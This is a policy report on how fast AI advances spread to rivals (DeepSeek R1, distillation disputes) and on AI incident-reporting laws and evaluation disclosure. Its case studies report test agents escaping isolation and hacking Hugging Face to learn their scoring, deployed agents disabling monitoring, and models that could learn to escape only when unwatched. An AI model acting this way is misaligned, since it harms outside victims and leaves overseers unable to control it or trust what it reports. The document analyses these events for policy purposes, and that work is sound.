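If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO saves compute because it doesn't need the second model, often as large as the first, that the usual alternative uses to estimate how well an answer is going.

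R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over about 5.3 million attempts. Its answers became longer, and it began to recheck its work partway through. But its answers mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 with several further stages of training, including one on thousands of example conversations. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME.

That was better than the AIME score OpenAI had announced in September, but one exam is a narrow comparison. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared the models on a broader set of tests, using a scale where the best model of the period scores 100, and found R1 about 12 points behind o1. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated R1 in May 2025. By this measure, the basic method took about four months to appear elsewhere, and o1's level of performance took eight and a half months.

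### What DeepSeek could have learned from OpenAI

The most useful news in the announcement was probably that more training kept helping. Reinforcement learning on this scale is expensive, and OpenAI had shown that the money would not be wasted. Still, the general direction was already public. Cloutier and colleagues note that every major AI company was publishing research on longer thinking by mid-2024.

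The product itself revealed less. Customers could see o1-preview's answers, summaries of its reasoning and how much hidden reasoning they were paying for, but not the reasoning itself. A rival could have collected the answers for training, but the problems DeepSeek used for R1-Zero already came with correct answers.

DeepSeek also had a lot of its own work to build on. Its researchers had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, and it finished V3 that December. DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI's announcement mainly where to apply tools it already had.

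### The dispute over copied outputs

American officials suspect that DeepSeek also took a shortcut by distilling a competitor's model without permission (training its own model on the other's outputs). Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and DeepSeek openly used R1's outputs to train several smaller models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), one with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) solved 72.6 percent of the AIME problems, almost as many as R1, while one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9 percent.

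The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI make this accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They write that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to train R1 and V3, and they list 12 American models that they say it distilled. However, at least eight of the 12 came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they could have contributed to later versions of R1 and V3 but not to the original R1. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, even came out after the period in which the agencies say the distillation happened. The list doesn't include o1, but it does include GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came out before R1, so the accusation could still be partly right.

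In a revised version of their paper, Guo and colleagues write that V3-Base was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have picked up some of their abilities indirectly. The researchers deny adding such answers on purpose in the last phase of the base model's training, but their denial does not cover the later stages that turned it into R1. R1-Zero is better evidence that DeepSeek got its result independently, because its rewards did not depend on imitation. But the researchers also think reinforcement learning worked because V3-Base had already been trained on a lot of written reasoning, some of which may have come from OpenAI's models.

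More recent accusations are more detailed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which partly gets around the practice of hiding the real chain of thought. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

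*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, also reports 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026 that Anthropic attributed to operators linked to Alibaba. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about Moonshot in September. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

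The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and the accusers alone hold most of the account records. SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified the counts, and that similar test scores cannot show whether a Chinese company copied a model or engineered its own. Lichtenberg (2026) describes an unresolved debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation generally legitimate but objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms.

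Distillation requires access to a model, so it can happen without any disclosure rule, and keeping every report to a regulator secret would not stop it. An unreleased model is much harder for a rival to distill, so a report about it could be more valuable to that rival.

### How far behind the followers are

R1 is only one case, but several groups now estimate how far other models trail the best closed ones. Some groups study open-weight models, which anyone can download, and others study Chinese models, though the two categories overlap heavily.

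Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, gave DeepSeek's V4 model nine tests in five fields. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking. One of the estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also covers hacking. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

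| Who measured | What they measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models in general, since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models in general, since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, public tests | 4 to 6 |
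| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Time for open-weight models to match the first leading agents | 5 to 6 |

The choice of test explains much of the variation. Developers can train a model for a public test, which makes it look closer to the leaders than it is. Results vary even among hacking tests. AISI found that V4-Pro was about five months behind on short tasks, but on a long simulated attack it did worse than a model released seven months earlier.

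It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open-weight models catch up twice as fast with each generation, but they have only three generations to compare. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out. Epoch AI put the average gap at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

Large jumps in ability also spread. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the biggest increases in hacking ability it had ever seen, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) suggested that the leaders were still well ahead. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. But Ruberry reports that by the end of September, about half a year after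 AISI's April results, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, rivalled Mythos at hacking.

All these lags start when a company releases its model, but the company may have known about the ability long before. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If a rival matches a model with that gap six months after release, the developer has been ahead for about 13 months. A disclosure deadline that starts with an internal test result could give away much more of a lead than the published lags suggest.

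### What spreads as an idea and what does not

Epoch AI says ideas travel between companies through gossip, job changes and attempts to reconstruct a product from public information. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited information. Several companies followed o1 within months, some using several times less computing power.

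Algorithms and architectures (the ways designers arrange a model's internal calculations) are the easiest things to pass on. The core of GRPO, for example, fits on one line. But Guo and colleagues write that a developer also needs hard questions, a reliable way of checking the answers and enough computing power. Mathematics exams supply plenty of questions with known answers. In software engineering, checking each attempt took a long time, a problem that anyone who read the paper would also have run into. DeepSeek therefore did little reinforcement learning there, and R1 was not much better than V3 at these tasks.

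To get past it, a company has to build training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts long tasks and a program scores the results. A company that learns the idea of an environment still needs thousands of working ones. Distillation can replace only part of this work, because models usually need their own trial and error to learn such tasks well. A rival may be able to collect plenty of text for distillation. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, were enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Claude. At MiniMax's number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have yielded only a little over 1 billion.

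Computing power is even harder to copy. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Even if those companies learned a new method on the day a model came out, they might need three months for a training run. Both use much more computing power for experiments than for final training, which suggests that they cannot simply copy finished recipes. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, but says the evidence is limited.

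Some algorithms, such as the transformer architecture behind most language models, also save more computing power as training runs get larger. Disclosing a method like that would help a rival with large data centres much more than a rival with small ones, even if both understood it perfectly.

Companies think their ideas are worth protecting. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategic papers on generative AI for six months. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers rate AI companies' openness out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers also changed some of the questions and the list of companies. A six-month embargo is about as long as many of the lags in the table, so some rivals may have matched the work by the time they can read about it.

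### Calculating the extra leak

One simple way to estimate the extra leak, which is what a rule adds to this ordinary spread, is:

extra leak = share of the advantage revealed × months by which rivals learn it earlier

Suppose a developer has a secret training method that rivals would discover after six months, but a rule makes the developer publish it after one month. Rivals learn it five months earlier, but they have the computers and data to use only half of it. The extra leak is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 months, equivalent to rivals getting the full benefit two and a half months early. These assumptions are invented, and changing them would change the result a great deal.

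| Illustration | Share rivals can use | Secret without the rule | Secret with the rule | Extra leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | One half | 6 months | 1 month | 2.5 months |
| The report says only that the method works | One tenth | 6 months | 1 month | 0.5 months |
| Rivals would not have found it for two years | One half | 24 months | 1 month | 11.5 months |
| An employee was about to take it to a rival | One half | 1 month | 1 month | None |

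Suppose a rule had made OpenAI publish o1's method on the day it announced the model. DeepSeek published a working method of its own just over four months later, so the rule could not have sped rivals up by much more than four months, or two if they could use only half of what they read. The figure would have been higher if the deadline had started when OpenAI first saw the result in its own tests. A rule that required only the scores and a general description would have leaked nothing extra after September 12, because OpenAI announced those itself.

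The formula is crude because it leaves out how rivals might react to learning that they are behind, and how a small head start may grow as a rival that learns a method early builds on it. The hardest number to find is how long the secret would have lasted without disclosure, since a company that wants to avoid disclosure has a strong reason to exaggerate it.

Estimating what a disclosure rule leaks also requires deciding which findings would have spread anyway. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) reject the argument that researchers may publish something risky because another group will soon publish it. They point out that every group could use this excuse, and ask researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. A disclosure rule should therefore be compared with a world in which no developer is under the rule. The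 estimate can leave out spread through theft, job changes and independent discovery, which would still happen in that world, but it should include spread through reports that other developers file because of the same rule.

### Who can act on a publication

The extra leak measures what competitors gain, but Shevlane and Dafoe look at deliberate misuse. They argue that a publication can help attackers more than defenders, or the reverse, depending on what each already knows and can do with the information. The attackers who benefit most can use a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. In the water-pump example, a government with its own AI laboratories could probably work out how to train such a model, while a lone criminal could not afford to. A well-funded criminal group that can retrain an open-weight model falls between the two and would gain the most from a published method.

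Defenders benefit from disclosure if a good remedy exists and they can spread it easily. Software often meets both conditions, since its maker can write a patch in weeks and send it over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Some viruses are worse, because no vaccine exists and one may be very hard to make.

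Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers have borrowed too readily from the way software flaws are disclosed. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version to show that the delay was futile. One of them compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so common for software flaws. But the software delay gives a company time to write a patch, and no similar fix could make the public less willing to believe convincing text.

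What a developer publishes matters too. Unskilled attackers can do little with basic results but a lot with code, trained models and easy-to-use tools. Shevlane and Dafoe add that even a purely theoretical paper can lead others to build those tools.

AI models are now doing some of that building, which weakens the argument for openness even in software. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Attackers who could not understand such fixes themselves can now use a model to exploit the flaws they reveal.

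AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models, currently about four to seven months for hacking, as time for defenders to prepare. If a developer told water utilities when it first found a dangerous ability, the utilities would also have the months before the model's release.

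## Laws on reporting frontier AI incidents

Under current US law, the company in the water-pump example could probably let those months pass without warning the utilities. A company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public unless there is also a data breach, harm to consumers or an effect on investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Three states and the European Union have written rules for reporting AI incidents, but most apply only after something has gone badly wrong. California's law probably did not require a report even when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

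### Three state laws and a European code

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

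The table draws on the text of SB 53, a summary of the RAISE Act by the insurance publisher IRMI, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the Code's text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The EU entries on confidentiality and fines come from the AI Act itself.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
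|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Almost the same four | The same four | A model's involvement in serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | None |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The European AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities |
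| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Specified information is exempt | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

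The 24-hour reports go to the police or another public safety authority that can respond. In California and New York, every frontier developer has to report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can be fined for not reporting.

European rules give a company two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. The shorter deadline for a breach than for a death makes sense if the aim is to limit further damage, since a breach may still be spreading.

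The American reports can be very brief. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. The Code's first report also covers the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's role, what the company has done, and what it thinks the authorities should do. An analysis of the cause can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and must submit a final report within 60 days after that. California and New York let a developer amend its report but do not require it to, which is a weakness in a rule with a 72-hour deadline.

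### Whether anyone has to be hurt

California's definition of a critical safety incident depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

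A developer has to report four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

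If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft under the first item only if someone was hurt. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a broader definition that includes property damage, so it can protect employees who report some thefts that the company does not have to report.

Only the deception item covers incidents in which nobody is harmed. It sensibly excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, since developers would otherwise have to report their own successful tests. But the developer also has to judge whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and two companies could disagree about the same behaviour.

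The Code defines near misses much as Wei and Heim do, but a near miss does not start a reporting deadline. Near misses appear only in the Code's list of patterns that a company should describe when it reports an actual incident. A company with many near misses but no serious incidents would have nothing to file under these deadlines.

### The federal bills

Three proposals in Congress would change these triggers, but none of them was law when Merken and Scarcella reviewed the rules in mid-September 2026.

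The Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a discussion draft, would have given developers 15 days to report incidents. Its sponsors never introduced it in that form. On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced its main provisions on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and cut the deadline to 72 hours. Developers would send reports to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

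The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report four kinds of incident, three of which need not involve any harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, a model's deceptive attempt to get around its controls, and the loss of control of a model. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, including one in internal use, but it would not require the under secretary to pass incident reports on to the secretary.

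The bill would also replace the incident-reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois, giving developers one reporting trigger and one deadline. But if a court struck down the federal reporting duties on free-speech grounds, the part of the bill that overrides state law might survive, in which case no one would receive either the federal or the state reports.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's draft would require reports on the widest range of events. According to Collab365 Spaces' *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*, developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to alert Congress to the most serious cases. The draft sets no penalty.

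The next table applies the rules to four events in which nobody is hurt.

| Event | The three state laws | EU Code | FRONTIER Act | Moran's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | No report | Report within 5 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 7 days |
| A model deceives its developer outside a test | Report only if catastrophic risk has materially risen | Report only if it leads to a listed harm | Report within 72 hours | Probably a report |
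| A model under test breaks into another company | Probably no report | Report within 5 days, if the AI Act covers the model | Probably a report within 72 hours | Probably a report |
| A test shows that a model could attack water utilities | No report | No report | No report | Report within 7 days |

Moran's draft is the only one that would clearly require the company in the water-pump example to report its finding within days. It is also the least developed of the proposals, and it would have to define "dangerous capabilities" carefully for a developer to know when the seven days had started.

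### When a company knows

The word "discovering" in SB 53 is vague, so a company can argue about when its 15 days begin. New York's deadline runs from when the company decides that an incident has happened or when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has, whichever comes first. A company could delay the decision by postponing a meeting, but it has much less control over when it learns the facts. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test.

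In Europe, the deadline starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. Suspecting a "reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm is enough. The victim of an AI attack may know about it well before the developer does, and so well before the deadline starts. Under the Code, companies must also look for incidents by checking police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

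None of these tests fully settles when the reporting deadline starts if the evidence is in a log that nobody has read. Agents can produce far more text than people can check, so a company may have a complete record of a break-in for days before any employee knows about it. If the deadline starts only when a person reads the log, a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one with good monitoring. A legislature could fix this by also treating a company as knowing what it would have known if it had followed its own monitoring plan.

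### Models that were never released

The American laws do not depend on release. Their thresholds concern computing power, and their report forms ask about internal use.

The rules in Europe are less clear. Kodama and Chen quote the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Yet signatories of the Code promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". A research version of a model already on sale is probably covered, since the Code treats different versions as one model for many purposes. But a company could argue that the Code does not cover an entirely new model that no customer has used.

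Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the European Commission's draft guidance on incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty. For general-purpose models, the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

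### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of internal research models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers without human direction.

The public learned about it in stages:

- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.
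- **July 21:** OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.
- **August:** METR published an independent investigation. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored.
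- **September:** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation.
- **November 16:** Bonta sued OpenAI.

It is not clear exactly when OpenAI knew. It must have known by July 21, and it could have suspected its own agents as soon as Hugging Face's announcement appeared. The table gives the deadline counted from each date, treating laws and bills not yet in force as if they had been.

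| Rule | Would it have covered the break-in? | Deadline if OpenAI knew on July 16 | Deadline if OpenAI knew on July 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | July 31 | August 5 |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Probably not | July 19 | July 24 |
| EU Code | Yes, if the AI Act covers the models | July 21 | July 26 |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | July 19 | July 24 |
| Moran's draft | Probably | July 23 | July 28 |

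California's law comes close to covering the case. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI had plainly lost control of the agents. But nobody has reported any deaths or injuries, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. That leaves the law's item on deception. The exclusion for tests may not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception, but the state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

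*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law, but by late August it was asking California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The request may be sincere, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make it, since it had already disclosed its own break-in and a stricter law would make its competitors disclose theirs.

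In Europe, the break-in would count as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a five-day reporting deadline. However, the Commission could not yet have punished a late report, because its enforcement powers would begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

OpenAI's public announcement on July 21 would have met every deadline in the table except the 72-hour ones, and it would have missed those only if the company had known since July 16. A faster deadline would have made little difference to when people first heard that OpenAI was responsible. A wider trigger would have mattered more, because it would have made the report compulsory. OpenAI had good reason to come forward because Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the break-in, but a company whose agents broke into a less attentive victim might not have that reason.

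Other incidents suggest this concern is real. Merken and Scarcella report that outside researchers have since identified more incidents that may involve OpenAI-linked agents. Anthropic has reported that some of its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

### What California's lawsuit adds

Bonta's complaint relies on general laws. He claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and misleading the public about it. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it operates, impose civil penalties and take any profits from the practices he describes. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the lawsuit singles OpenAI out. No court has ruled on the claims.

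The lawsuit shows that a state can respond to an incident its reporting law misses, but slowly. Bonta filed it 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. His office had also subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A subpoena can obtain far more detail than the short statement SB 53 requires, but officials have to know about an incident before they can ask about it. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to give detailed information about dozens of other incidents.

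The complaint also mentions a finding that may fit SB 53 better than the break-in does. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If they did this outside a test, and it involved deception and materially raised catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report, because the reports are confidential. The office's first annual report, due from January 1, 2027, will contain only anonymous, combined information.

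### What a report gives away and who could use it

A report of the kind California requires would give a competitor very little. One sentence saying that agents under test had escaped and entered another company's servers would confirm that the models could do this, but it would not explain how OpenAI trained them. OpenAI itself published more in August, when it wrote that its models were "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across several computer systems without sufficient safeguards. A confidential report repeating that statement after it was public would have leaked nothing more.

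A full European report is more sensitive because its analysis of the cause must describe the inputs used, the model's outputs and any failures of its safeguards. Someone who obtained this analysis could use it to repeat the incident, and would also learn how the developer's security works. The Code reduces this risk by letting the company send the analysis after the first report, when it may already have fixed the weakness. But the first report includes the chain of events, so the AI Office could hold details of an unfixed weakness for weeks.

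Every extra recipient of an incident report adds to the risk of a leak, as with Europe's reports on software flaws. California may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, federal officials and other state agencies, but it must first seriously consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

The benefit of reporting depends on whether someone who can prevent the next incident hears about it. The state incident-reporting laws are weak here because they don't require developers to tell victims or require the state to warn other developers. All 50 states have separate laws on telling people when a breach exposes certain personal data. If Anthropic's testing environment had the same weakness as OpenAI's, Anthropic might learn nothing from a report to California until the annual summary, and perhaps nothing useful even then. New York's first summary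 is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

An agency could do much better by sending a short warning to every frontier developer within a day or two. Without naming the company, it could report that agents had escaped from a certain kind of test environment and recommend that developers check their own. Competitors might guess which company it was, since there are few frontier developers, but they would learn little about the company's abilities. Any organization the agents broke into should get more detail, because it has to find out what they reached and whether they are still in its systems.

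In October 2026, a letter from scientists called for AI companies to make such breaches public. The case for publication is strong when other people may be victims without knowing it, or when the only public account comes from the company responsible. Publication would also address the problem with the October monitoring finding, which is that nobody outside government can tell whether the law worked. The main objection is that immediate publication could expose a weakness before anyone has fixed it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish, within a few weeks, the date, the companies involved, the harm and whether the danger is over, but not the method. This would reveal about as much as Project Zero's early notices, and would help attackers less if the break-in had already ended.

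### The fear of looking

A duty to report incidents can discourage companies from monitoring for them, just as a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing. The loss-of-control trigger in the FRONTIER Act could make this worse if it covered every escape from a test environment, however brief. A company might respond by making its tests easier to pass. It might also penalize models during training whenever it caught them escaping, which could teach them to escape only when they were unlikely to be caught. In either case, the number of reports would fall while the danger stayed the same or grew.

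OpenAI's experience could strengthen that fear. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October report about disabled monitoring and research the company published a month later on how more capable models are harder to supervise. Using a company's publications against it may be fair, particularly if it misled people elsewhere. But another company's lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to do such research, or at least not to publish it.

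Aviation offers a partial model for reporting AI incidents. In the United States, pilots and other aviation workers can report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, which has no power to discipline them. Those who report promptly and voluntarily almost always avoid punishment, which gives them a reason to report small failures. Crashes go to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence, so people cannot use a confidential report to hide a disaster.

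The new AI laws do not separate collecting incident reports from enforcing the law. Illinois sends each report to the attorney general, who can sue the company. New York's office must consider passing reports to the state's attorney general, and California's attorney general can forward them to other officials. The EU offers companies some reassurance. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

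An AI version of the aviation system could protect developers from penalties for a near miss if they reported it within 72 hours and fixed the cause. The protection would not cover incidents that hurt someone, false reports, or companies that repeatedly ignored the same problem. Such a system would give developers a reason to look for near misses, which no current AI law clearly does.

But it may work less well for AI companies than it does for pilots. Thousands of pilots file reports, so it is hard to tell who wrote one, but there are only a handful of AI companies, and anyone who follows AI could probably tell which one an anonymous report came from. A pilot who ignores a near miss may also die in the next accident, while an AI company's mistakes can mostly harm other people. The closest equivalent to a pilot may be an employee. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage these risks from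 retaliation if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and anyone can report an incident to the state. The FRONTIER Act would also let the public report incidents, but it doesn't protect employees who do.

Aviation also depends on investigators. The US government tried something similar for computer security in 2022 by creating the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board published a thorough investigation of a break-in at Microsoft in 2024, but it could not demand evidence, and no law guaranteed its existence. The government dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating an attack on US telephone companies. The FRONTIER Act would not give the new under secretary the power to demand documents either. METR acted as an independent investigator after the Hugging Face break-in, but it has no legal right to a company's records.

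### Carrying out California's law

SB 53 depends on an emergency office making good use of the reports it gets. *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California could make the law work. It describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts developers to manage their own risks and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

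The report identifies incident information as one of the weak points. It says California needs to ensure the government receives enough of it and decide how to separate urgent reports from routine ones. Singer and colleagues also want the state to become better able to evaluate models, since an office that cannot test a developer's account has to trust it. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve. Several of the people involved have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. One of the writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

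Better administration of California's law cannot change which incidents developers must report. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the law does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident. Unless the legislature amends that definition, another break-in like the one at Hugging Face might again go unreported. New York's law is more flexible because the state's new office can write rules that require additional reports.

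## Sharing the results of AI evaluations

Most of the new reporting laws cover incidents, so a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a test can usually decide whom to tell and how much to say. A bare result gives outsiders little to check, but the full details could help someone misuse the model and would spoil the test for later models. Since 2024 several groups have proposed ways to divide the details among recipients, and in 2026 four frontier developers let an outside evaluator see much more than they published.

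### One test at five levels of detail

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an unreleased model could help someone with little training to grow a dangerous virus. Specialists write 200 questions, each asking the model to explain why a laboratory experiment failed. It gets 62 percent right, compared with 40 percent for trained virologists. The developer could publish any of the following.

| Level of detail | Example | What an overseer could do with it | What it could give away |
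|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "High risk" | Ask questions or demand safeguards | The existence of a dangerous ability |
| Score | 62 percent, against 40 for virologists | Compare the model with people and with older models | How far ahead the developer is |
| Method | One attempt per question, with web search and no safeguards | Judge whether the score is too high or too low | Ways to get more out of a model |
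| Questions | All 200, with the correct answers | Look for errors, and run the same test on other models | The test itself, and the problems that specialists think hold attackers back |
| Model's answers | Its explanation of each failure | Check the marking | Working advice on growing a virus |

A score means little without a description of the test method. If a model has a 30 percent chance of answering each question correctly, it will score about 30 percent with one attempt per question, but about 97 percent with ten independent attempts if any correct answer counts. Both scores are accurate, but the higher one is more relevant when an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise a good answer.

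Developers tend to leave out details of their evaluations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' published reports with a checklist for chemical and biological tests. None of the reports fully described how the company had got the best performance out of its model. None included an example question or specified what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

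Outsiders also seldom repeat safety research. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, none of ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The evidence is weak because a single reader checked only ten papers, but even the upper end of the study's margin of error puts the share of papers citing such a check at 28 percent.

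### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

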